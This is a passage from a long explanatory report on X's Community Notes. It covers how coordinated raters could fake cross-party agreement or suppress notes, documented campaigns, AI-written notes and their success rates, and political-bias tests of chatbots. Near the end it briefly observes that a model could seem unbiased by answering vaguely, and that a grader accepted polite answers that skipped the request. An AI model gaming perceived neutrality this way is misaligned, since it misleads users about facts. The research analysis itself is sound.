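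In the simplified scoring example, two more votes could be enough to hide Note B. Four of five raters in each camp had marked it Helpful, which gave it a score of 0.5. If two more right-leaning raters mark it Not Helpful, average support on the right falls from 0.80 to 0.57 and the score falls to about 0.386. That is below the 0.40 a note needs to appear and the 0.39 at which some displayed notes disappear. Real notes usually have more ratings, so two votes would rarely be enough.

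Those two raters can use their own accounts and vote as they would on any note they dislike. Partisans who want to get a bad note approved need at least four Helpful ratings from accounts that the algorithm places in the other camp, and a campaign with thousands of volunteers may have very few such accounts.

People can veto a note without coordinating, as the Los Angeles case suggests. On a single note, independent votes against it can look much like an organized campaign. DiResta thinks the system works very well on scams, AI-generated images and miracle cures, where no political camp has a reason to defend the claim.

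### Manufacturing agreement

The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so a group controlling several accounts could build rating histories that make the accounts appear to disagree. If those accounts then supported the same note, the algorithm could wrongly count their votes as agreement between people with opposing views. Selvam and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus".

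They tested the idea in simulations on X's public data, without touching live notes. For notes less than two weeks old, they estimated how many extra ratings would lift each one over the threshold. The table gives the share of these notes that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift over it. The first column of results is based on the range of viewpoints that their simulated accounts reached, and the second on the wider range found among real raters.

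| Notes scoring below | Range reached in simulation | Range among real raters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is 10.7%, but 7.0% is better supported because the simulated accounts never reached the most extreme viewpoints. Neither figure is the share of false notes that an attacker could get displayed, because a low score means weak support across camps, and some low-scoring notes may be accurate but rated by few people. An attack of this size could not get notes displayed that raters had clearly rejected.

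Selvam and colleagues also found that, in rare cases, a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score. The score is the height of a fitted line at factor zero, and one extreme rating can tilt the line enough to raise that height.

Manipulating one note would cost an estimated $30.50, not counting the effect of X's other safeguards. This consists of $30 for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each and 50 cents of labour, at California's minimum wage, to cast ten votes. The estimate includes only one month of phone service, although accounts must be at least six months old to join the programme. However, an attacker could spread the cost across several notes by reusing the accounts.

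The estimate also assumes that nobody else responds, but new raters may quickly remove a bad note's status unless the attacker keeps adding votes.

### Defences against false agreement

X's main new defence is to calculate a second score using only the ratings it requests through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X doesn't display the note.

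Asking a random sample of contributors to rate each note helps because attackers can choose which note to target but not whom X asks. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample, raising the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. The 1% is the researchers' illustration, and the real gain depends on how many people X asks and how many answer.

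Older checks make it harder to use the same accounts repeatedly. X looks for accounts that vote together unusually often and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to gather more ratings. New raters must rate at least ten notes before their ratings can count, according to *Contributor Scores*, a page of X's Community Notes documentation. Requiring four Helpful ratings from each camp is less effective, since an attacker who can imitate both camps can supply them.

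Some of the paper's authors work for xAI and have an interest in making the defences look good, although they also published a weakness in their own product. The lead author had been an intern on their team. X introduced the new filter before the paper appeared and released its code. The paper explains why the filter should make attacks harder but doesn't report a test of it, so independent researchers should run one.

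Most of these checks can only keep a note from appearing. If hostile raters have pushed down an accurate note's score, a second score from solicited ratings won't restore it under the rule Selvam and colleagues describe. Discarding the ratings of accounts that vote together could help correct scores that were pushed up or down, but only if X can tell a coordinated group from people who simply share an opinion.

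### Keeping good notes hidden

Selvam and colleagues ran their analysis in reverse and found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold. They caution against reading exact vote counts from this result, because some of X's other rules make removal harder and others make it easier.

Truong and colleagues used their simulated ratings to study suppression across a whole system. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as on X. Each note had a true helpfulness and a political lean, and each rater had a leniency and a political lean.

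Even with only honest raters, the share of helpful notes the algorithm missed rose from around 40% to more than 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. Any manipulation would add to this loss.

The researchers then introduced "bad raters", who rated weak notes honestly but marked down most or all of the notes they considered good enough to display. In the first test, these raters acted independently and marked down good notes regardless of politics. Once about 12% of all raters did this consistently, the algorithm displayed no helpful notes.

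At that point, every note still on display was unhelpful because the helpful ones had disappeared. The proportion of unhelpful notes that the algorithm mistakenly displayed barely changed, so the remaining notes were its ordinary errors. The simulated attackers never tried to promote bad notes, so this test doesn't measure false consensus.

The breakdown came from the filter that drops raters who often disagree with the outcome. When there were few bad raters, their votes often went against the outcome, so the filter removed most of them. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they changed so many outcomes that their votes no longer looked unusual.

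In a second test, which was closer to a political campaign, bad raters attacked only notes that leaned one way. The share of those notes that was suppressed began to rise when about 5% of raters joined the attack and reached 100% at about 20%. Notes leaning the other way were unaffected, so the system would have kept correcting only one side. When the other raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

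The filter is the only production safeguard that Truong and colleagues describe in their simulation. Switching it off made little difference to the coordinated attacks, and most of the raters it removed in those tests were honest. They don't say they included X's checks for accounts that vote together, so a coordinated group might need to be larger on the real platform.

The percentages also refer to all raters. The X data behind the simulation contained 1,153,498 raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 people and 12% about 138,000. Nobody has documented a campaign of that size. But a group that wants to hide one note only needs votes on that note. In Wack and Warren's data, the median critical note on a post that Grok judged false had 45 ratings, so nine people would be a fifth of its raters. The simulation didn't test attacks on single notes, but nine votes could well decide whether a note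 near the threshold is shown.

### Attempts in real campaigns

The clearest political case comes from the 2024 UK general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that defended 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The five accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also regularly wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of them were active almost exclusively during the election.

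The identical wording and the voting pattern are good evidence of coordination, but the evidence that the group succeeded is weaker. Indicator found that notes on these posts lost their Helpful status more often than usual, but notes on political posts are less stable anyway. Other Conservative supporters may also have voted the same way without knowing about the group. Five votes could have changed the status of notes close to the threshold. Indicator acknowledges that the group didn't always succeed and that some of its objections were right.

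Nobody knows who ran the accounts, and neither the Conservative Party nor X answered Indicator's questions before publication. The case therefore doesn't establish that the party organised the voting.

The claim about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign names a culprit but has weaker sourcing. The Federalist's *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (October 2024) accused the campaign of using its server on Discord, a chat platform, to organise votes on notes. The conservative outlet published screenshots in which a Democratic National Committee employee appeared to ask volunteers to vote down a note on a campaign post. It also alleged that staff wrote notes against Republican posts and asked volunteers to approve those notes.

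The server was real, since the Harris-Walz campaign's *Discord* guide invited supporters to join it. The Daily Dot's *Harris-Walz Discord locked down after user leaks chats* reported that the server had stopped accepting new members and that the campaign had not commented. It described the screenshots without saying whether it had authenticated them. The screenshots came from the Federalist article's author, an X user known as "Reddit Lies", who said he had copied the server's contents before he was banned.

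The note may have been wrong. It accused the campaign of taking a Trump remark about the "enemy within" out of context, but according to the Daily Dot, Trump's defenders supported this by citing a separate comment he made at another event.

The Daily Dot took the note's absence as a sign that people had voted it down, but about nine in ten notes never appear anyway. The Federalist conceded that the attempts on X were "largely ineffective". Efforts to promote notes would probably have struggled because the scoring method would mostly have counted Harris volunteers' votes as support from one side. The Blaze reported that Elon Musk said X was looking into the claims. A proper investigation would authenticate the messages and compare when they were sent with when each note was rated. Until someone does that, the screenshots are evidence that people asked for votes, but little evidence of whether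 the requests worked.

Individual influencers have also asked for votes. According to CJR, a note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy took about three hours to earn Helpful status, then lost it after the Telegram appeal of March 2025. The timing suggests the appeal may have caused the loss, but CJR didn't identify who cast the votes.

A government could manipulate notes far more than these groups could. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommends that Meta leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data show that its defences work. The board also opposes introducing notes during wars and other crises, when armed groups or governments might use the ratings to make propaganda look credible.

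### Open data helps both sides

An attacker can use X's public code and ratings to estimate, at almost no cost, how the system would treat an account or a note. The 48-hour delay before X releases ratings makes an attack harder to follow as it happens, but it doesn't hide how the algorithm works.

Researchers need the same material to find weaknesses and manipulation campaigns. Selvam and colleagues used it to find the false-consensus flaw, and Truong and colleagues ran the published code because Meta and TikTok gave them nothing comparable. Toronto Metropolitan University's dashboard, described in the Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*, includes proposed notes that the public never sees on X. Anyone can use it to look for suppressed corrections, as DiResta did.

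Keeping the data private would do little to stop the most common kind of attack. The organisers on Telegram only had to link to a note and ask for votes. Detailed data is much more useful for faking agreement, which is already harder to do, so secrecy would probably hinder auditors more than attackers.

Outsiders can't make these checks on the other large systems. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) complains that nobody can verify how much people contribute on Meta or TikTok. Meta told the board that it plans to publish notes, ratings and status histories much as X does. The board did not yet have access to that data and instead received some high-level figures in confidence.

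Even X's data don't show who is behind an account or why people voted as they did. Publishing contributors' names would make campaigns easier to trace, but it would also expose honest raters to harassment. The Oversight Board considers anonymity so important that it wants Meta to keep crowd notes out of repressive countries until the company can show that it protects contributors.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes displayed from one side. In their simulation, a successful campaign cut that share from about 20% to about 1%. An auditor would need an independent way to tell which side a note favoured, because the attack made the algorithm's estimates unreliable. A fall could also mean that one side's notes had become worse, so someone would still have to check their accuracy.

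### One note or every answer

Community Notes is easier for outsiders to attack, and Grok is easier for its owner to change without anyone noticing:

| Manipulation | Who can do it | What it changes | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting down a good note | A group of contributors | One note at a time | Ratings, after 48 hours |
| Faking agreement on a bad note | A group with accounts that look opposed | One note at a time | Ratings, after 48 hours |
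| Changing the rules for notes | X | Potentially every note | Published code, which outsiders can rerun |
| Changing an assistant's training or instructions | The company that runs it | Potentially every answer | The answers, and any instructions the company publishes |

A single note can be a valuable target, because removing it from a viral post hides the correction from every later viewer. A campaign to control notes across a whole election would have to organize votes on post after post, and each round of votes would give X and outside researchers more evidence of the manipulation.

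Elon Musk, who owns X, could order a change to the Community Notes scoring rules as easily as a change to Grok, without recruiting any voters. In February 2025, Community Notes corrected posts claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had a 4% approval rating, along with some of Musk's own posts. Musk then claimed without evidence that governments and the media were gaming the system and said he was working to "fix" it, CJR reported. If X changed the rules without publishing the new code, researchers could run the old code on the public ratings and find notes whose status no longer matched. X could prevent this by withholding the data, but people would notice that too.

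Public records don't guarantee a quick response. Indicator published its findings on the British accounts more than a year after the election, too late for voters to see any corrections they had missed before voting. But the records did let it count the votes against each note. Someone who suspects that xAI has altered Grok has no similar record of how Grok reached each verdict, and can only compare new answers with old ones that somebody happened to save.

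## Notes written by AI and approved by the crowd

Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes on X, and human contributors rate these notes like any others. In principle, this combines an AI assistant's speed with the crowd's approval. By June 2026, more than half of the notes shown to the public came from X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All six authors work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, so they are judging their own product. But they have published the Community Writer's code, and outsiders can check its success rate against X's public data.

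### How a doubted post reaches an AI writer

Human contributors can write a note on any post. AI note writers must choose posts from four feeds, which X compiles from signs that users doubt a post. These signs can be explicit, such as a request made through the note-request feature, or implicit, such as the reply "@grok is this true?" A single implicit sign can put a post in the largest feed, and the post moves into smaller feeds as more people ask for a note. X also considers whether each person's earlier requests led to Helpful notes.

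The figures below cover June 2–29, 2026. The last column shows how many of the posts with a Helpful human-written note also appeared in each feed.

| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Posts with a Helpful human note that it included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXL | One implicit sign | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
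| Small | Several requests, strongest signs | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |

The XXL feed is the fastest, and a tenth of its posts arrived within nine minutes of publication. It also contains the most posts that need no note.

Besides prompting a reply, a question to Grok can therefore make the post a candidate for a note that everyone would see.

### Entry checks and quotas

A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes, which X checks automatically. At least 95% must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained by X on past ratings, which estimates whether a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

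None of these checks tests whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. They also exclude few developers. Of 65 accounts that started the process, five failed the ClaimOpinion check, 28 stopped before publishing anything and 32 published notes.

Each admitted writer then gets a daily quota, which depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all notes

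One version of this calculation covers the last 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can publish 50 notes a day, rising to 200 at 15% and the maximum of 500 at 20%. Among human-written notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful, so the hit rate is the difference between the two, 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could publish about five notes a day.

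The quota discourages spam, but it also rewards writing about topics such as scams over contested political facts. Suppose a writer has 100 notes that count, of which 20 are Helpful, five are Not Helpful and 75 are undecided. Its hit rate is 15%, so it can publish 200 notes a day. If it then writes 25 accurate notes on election rumours and raters deadlock on all of them, its hit rate falls to 12% and its quota to 110.

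### How the Community Writer works

The Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers and has to meet the same quotas. It handles a post in five steps:

1. It selects posts. A model predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note from anyone, using the post's text, its views and reposts, and the author's history with notes. In the XXL feed, the model let through only 17.1% of posts.
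2. It drafts notes. Two Grok models, one of them trained further on Community Notes data, search the web and X. Each can write up to three drafts or decline to write any, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each.
3. It filters the drafts. One filter predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, and another looks for mistakes that sank the program's recent notes. A third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the linked pages. If a note says that a video is old, the source has to show the same video.
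4. It tries again. The program may reconsider a very new post after 45 minutes, when users have had time to react. If it has published a note that isn't yet Helpful, it may propose a revised one after one hour and again after three.
5. It deletes weak notes. Every minute, another model checks the ratings from the left, centre and right, and it can delete a note after as few as three ratings.

The screenshot filter might have stopped the unsupported AI-written draft about the "No Kings" protest.

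The June figures, added up across the feeds, show that the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted 40,000, of which 3,600 were rated Helpful. It discarded five out of six drafts before any contributor saw them.

The selection model, like the quota, favours posts on which raters are likely to agree. It predicts whether a note will win approval, not whether the post is false. On the XXL feed, it dropped some posts that later got a Helpful note from a human, cutting the feed's coverage of such posts from 73.4% to 55.8%. Miller and colleagues don't report how many false political posts it dropped.

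### The results for June

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, while receiving 22% of all ratings. Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely as other notes to reach Helpful status, and they received 55% of views of Helpful notes.

The share of ratings is low partly because the program deletes some notes early. If it removes a weak note after four ratings, it saves other volunteers the effort of rating it, but this doesn't make the remaining notes any better.

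Speed also helped. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it deleted.

Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no note from a human and 30% had none from an AI. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. But some of those posts may not have interested any human writer.

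### An outside trial

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI note writer they built. They work at MIT, though both have co-written a paper with members of X's Community Notes team. Their program prompted Grok to search the web and X for sources from across the political spectrum. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it.

From November 2025 to January 2026, the program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. About half of the posts had notes of both kinds. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were Helpful:

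| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 points |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 points |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 points |

The AI notes scored higher with every group, but their advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. After Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between individual notes and raters, the advantage on a scale from 0 (Not Helpful) to 1 (Helpful) was about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters and fell to only 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

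Their main model describes the advantage as a curve, where f is the rater factor and positive values are on the right:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

This gives AI notes an advantage of 0.10 among raters at −0.5 and 0.01 among raters at +0.5. The advantage turns negative beyond about +0.55, so the most right-leaning raters slightly preferred human notes. Human notes had almost equal support from left and right, while AI notes had more support overall, but more of it came from the left. The imbalance matters because bridging gives a note little credit for extra approval from one camp.

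Raters may have preferred the AI notes because of their sources. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of the AI notes but only 1.6% of the human ones, which linked far more often to other posts on X. Raters credited the AI notes with good sources more often and complained less often about bias. But among unfavourable ratings, they ticked "incorrect" about equally often for both kinds (24.0% for AI notes, 22.6% for human ones), so the preference doesn't seem to come from fewer perceived errors. The AI's most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes, often because it had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

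### Fewer Helpful notes despite better ratings

Only 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing explains at least part of this gap. An AI writer must wait until users flag a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and X's scoring method pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings.

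Li and Bakker checked this explanation by comparing only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. The gap shrank to 1.21 percentage points (21.58% against 22.79%), but the comparison covers just 405 notes, too few to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

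These checks suggest that the AI notes were at least as acceptable as the human ones, though any advantage was small. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest.

### Why the success rates disagree

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* seems to contradict Li and Bakker. The think tank, which uses the study to argue against European-style platform regulation, examined all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to late March 2026. AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, and these reached Helpful status about twice as often as human notes.

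R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of Helpful notes among those with either Helpful or Not Helpful status. The same calculation for Li and Bakker's trial, and a correction to R Street's figure for human notes, make the results easier to compare:

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street, without notes that call a post accurate (calculated) | 18.0% | 10.9% |
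| Li and Bakker, notes on the same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| R Street, only notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker, only notes with a verdict (calculated) | 92% | 81% |

In about 18% of human notes, the writer calls the post accurate, and X never displays those notes. AI writers can't submit such notes, so excluding them makes the comparison between human and AI notes fairer.

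The choice of posts probably matters more. Human notes succeeded 8.9% of the time across the whole programme but 18.0% on the posts in Li and Bakker's trial, which users had already flagged. Much of the AI advantage in R Street's data may therefore come from writing notes on posts where any decent note is more likely to succeed.

AI notes have a higher verdict success rate in both studies because they seldom reach Not Helpful status. But the rate excludes most notes, including those on which raters deadlocked. A writer with one successful note would score 100% even if all their other notes drew lukewarm or divided ratings.

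R Street used this rate to project that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would become Helpful if enough people rated them. The 7,040 exclude notes that X's polarisation filter had blocked. The projection is almost certainly too high. In Li and Bakker's trial, only 29.4% of AI notes with at least 50 ratings were Helpful. At that rate, about 2,100 of the 7,040 notes would become Helpful.

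The Community Writer's rate is about 9% if deleted notes count, lower than either study's figure for AI notes. It works through much larger feeds than a small research project would, so more of its notes are on posts that few people see.

### Who is in charge?

AI's share of Helpful notes grew quickly. Indicator put it at an average of 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. Indicator (2026) also reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. It believed hobbyists and researchers ran these accounts.

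Most AI-written notes turned out to come from X itself. After Miller and colleagues published their paper and code, DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with Indicator's editors, reported that six accounts running the Community Writer had produced 55% of all Helpful notes in September and more than 90% of all notes by AI writers. DiResta and her co-authors conclude that X gave moderation power to its users and has now taken much of it back.

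X holds that it doesn't matter who or what writes a note as long as people decide whether to show it. Miller and colleagues write that users, "not the platform or an AI", control which notes appear. Keith Coleman, who oversees the programme and co-wrote the paper, told Indicator in May that the growing number of AI notes on display shows that people value them.

X is right that the Community Writer doesn't make the final decision. Before one of its notes gets Helpful status, contributors from both camps have to approve it under the same scoring rules as any other note. X's staff could not have used the Community Writer to force a correction onto the Los Angeles posts or a false note onto someone else's.

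But X now controls much of the process before that decision. Its software chooses which posts to work on, how to word the notes, which drafts to discard and which notes to delete before many people have rated them. If someone at X wanted fewer corrections of one politician's posts, they could change the program to skip those posts, without having to win any votes. Other writers could still cover them, but probably more slowly and less often. Nobody has reported X doing this, and researchers could look for it by checking whether the Community Writer skips posts that other writers cover.

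Competitors would struggle to fill such a gap. DiResta and her co-authors point out that X can use Grok and search its own platform for free, while outsiders have to pay for both. Writers also get a larger quota as they earn more Helpful notes, and only those with a net 100 Helpful notes in 90 days can see ratings in real time. But the Community Writer's success rate is similar to that of other leading bots and below that of some of the most prolific human writers.

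Concentration also means that one program's error can recur in notes on hundreds of posts, much as Grok can repeat a mistake to everyone who asks. The Community Writer runs on Grok models, so a note that agrees with Grok's reply to the same post only weakly confirms that reply. Human notes aren't always independent of Grok either, since 2.6% of those in Li and Bakker's trial linked to Grok's account.

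### Letting raters edit the draft

X has tried giving contributors more say over the wording. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, a contributor with a strong record flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the software decides which suggestions to use in the next version. This tool produced the mistaken draft on the Los Angeles rumour.

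*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined every such note up to May 5, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Feedback generally made the notes more helpful. The largest gains came when someone challenged the draft's main claim, especially if that person was an active contributor. The software often adopted factual corrections and added context, but rarely adopted opinions about whether the post deserved a note. That may be a weakness, since the most common complaint about AI writers is that their notes are unnecessary.

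Even so, Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by a human or an AI alone. De and colleagues say a key reason is that too few people participated. Only 285 revisions both used a suggestion and had enough ratings to compare the versions before and after. Each note requires more work from volunteers, and few of them do it. Most Collaborative Notes were on posts that had no other note, so the successful ones still add some coverage.

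### A better draft can still deadlock

DiResta built her own AI note writer to help correct election rumours during the 2026 midterms. The bot watches for requests about US elections, and several models choose the posts, draft the notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before submitting it.

The first obstacle is finding the facts. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and officials may explain an incident only on Facebook or X, where the bot can't always read the posts. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the explanation. It can look up a polling place's closing time fairly easily, but explaining a video of a ballot worker doing something odd requires someone who knows what happened.

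The second obstacle is that even an accurate, neutrally worded note may not get people to agree. DiResta's example is a note on the viral false rumour that James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, had been hospitalised in a mental institution. The bot could cite a fact-checking site that had already examined the rumour.

The Los Angeles rumour is stronger evidence because its outcome was recorded. In DiResta's data, bot-written debunking notes failed just as human-written ones did.

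Good drafting may still help with less bitter disputes. In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones. Some of that difference arises because AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, but calmer wording and better sources could also contribute. A rewrite can fix a note that people object to because it sounds sarcastic, but it won't help when they object because they believe the election was stolen.

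### What happens to the volunteers

AI assistants and AI note writers could both reduce the number of people who take part in Community Notes. Participation fell below Zhou and Hou's projection after Grok arrived, and Indicator reports that Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in proposed notes. They suggested that AI may be "more of a substitute, rather than complement" for Community Notes, but acknowledged that their data couldn't show what caused the drop.

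The two systems may also complement each other. People mostly ask Grok about posts that never get a note, and X now uses some of those questions to find posts for AI writers. R Street found that human contributors kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026.

More recent figures suggest that AI has both added notes and replaced some human ones. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between September 1, 2025, the day before the first AI writer joined, and September 20, 2026. If X's six accounts wrote 55% of the later total, people now write at most 84 Helpful notes for every 100 they wrote before AI writers joined (186 × 0.45). The periods don't match exactly, but a fall of about a sixth or more is hard to explain if AI notes only added to human ones.

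AI may not have caused that fall. Indicator had already reported signs of fatigue among contributors in 2025. But volunteers have less reason to write a note when a bot has already written one, and those who stop writing may also stop rating. Miller and colleagues hope AI notes will instead keep people in the programme, because they think people enjoy rating notes that end up on display. They calculate that 29% of ratings on Community Writer notes go to ones that become Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by X's top writers, but they haven't tested whether this improves retention.

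X could test whether AI notes displace human ones or fill a gap by keeping the Community Writer away from a random share of posts. AI would be displacing human contributors if they wrote many more Helpful notes on those posts, and filling a gap if most of those posts got no note at all.

The programme depends more on raters than on writers. A note usually needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful, and in June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer. AI can write an almost unlimited number of notes, but they all need ratings from the same volunteers. In the seven months that R Street studied, raters ticked "not needed" on AI notes 277,282 times. Assuming 1.5 minutes per rating, as R Street does, this took them about 6,900 hours.

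R Street proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. That would make better use of raters' time, but it would also direct more attention to X's own accounts. R Street also suggests adding AI raters, with less weight than human ones. If the AI raters' votes could help get a note displayed, X could no longer say that only people decide what appears.

More ratings would mainly help notes that few people have seen, and would do much less for those on which raters already disagree.

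## Could an assistant answer to both camps?

An AI-written note on X needs approval from both camps before the public sees it, but Grok's replies need no approval. Researchers have designed several ways to make AI-written text depend on the judgment of people who disagree with each other, and a company could adapt most of them to an assistant's answers.

### Four requirements

People in opposing camps would have good reason to trust an assistant's verdicts if it met four requirements:

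- Accuracy. Its verdicts match the best available evidence.
- Equal treatment of mirrored claims. Two claims mirror each other if they favour different sides but have equally good evidence. If the vote feed in Los Angeles had left out Karen Bass's votes for a minute instead of Spencer Pratt's, the assistant should have rejected a fraud claim from her supporters just as firmly.
- No hidden control by one party. A company can set the rules, but outsiders must be able to see when it changes them.
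- A way to contest an answer. Someone who thinks a verdict is wrong can challenge it before people the company doesn't choose, and a successful challenge changes what later readers see.

An assistant could treat both parties equally by being wrong about them equally often, so it would have to meet all four.

### What tests of even-handedness measure

Developers' published tests of political bias mostly check whether a model treats opposing sides equally. Anthropic gives a model pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that it weakens it. An AI grader checks whether the model put equal effort into both answers. The test also measures how well the model engages with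 opposing views and how often it refuses.

Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The top three are too close to rank confidently, particularly since Anthropic used its own model as the grader. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, and the two sets of grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

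OpenAI found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* explains that the test covers ChatGPT's written answers but not web search, which relies on separate systems to find and choose sources. Those systems may matter more than the model's phrasing when a story is breaking.

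Neither test measures whether a verdict is right. Writing an equally good essay for each side is fair when someone asks for an argument, but giving equal weight to "Pratt got no votes" and "Pratt got votes" would be a factual error. A test for an AI arbiter would compare verdicts on pairs of mirrored claims and would need to include longer conversations. Anthropic's test uses single questions about US politics, according to a summary on Plushcap, so it would miss the shifts that Timoneda found once Grok had learned a user's views. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

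In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. With a small change to the prompt, many models took a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models.

Perceived slant is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show whether an answer was accurate. When a model correctly calls a popular rumour false, some of the people who believe the rumour will see the answer as biased. The model could remove that impression by answering more vaguely.

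### A machine for finding common ground

The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is an important precedent for letting opposed groups judge AI-written text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had four steps:

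1. Each member privately wrote an opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The software used the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election.
3. Members ranked the statements that did best, and the software returned the winner to the group.
4. Members wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system used them to draft revised versions for another vote.

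In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Groups also ended up less divided, which didn't happen when people simply exchanged opinions.

Participants judged whether they endorsed a statement, which suits a question like the voting age. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper about the system, explains that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of the information in people's opinions. That could be a serious weakness in a factual dispute. A group split over the Los Angeles rumour might all endorse a statement that officials should explain vote updates more clearly, and still not learn whether any batch had excluded Pratt.

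The simulated election contributed most to the statements' success. A small, older model trained on people's actual preferences also predicted their rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model. A company that wanted to predict cross-party approval of factual answers would therefore need many real ratings, and X has more than 235 million.

### Merging several notes into one

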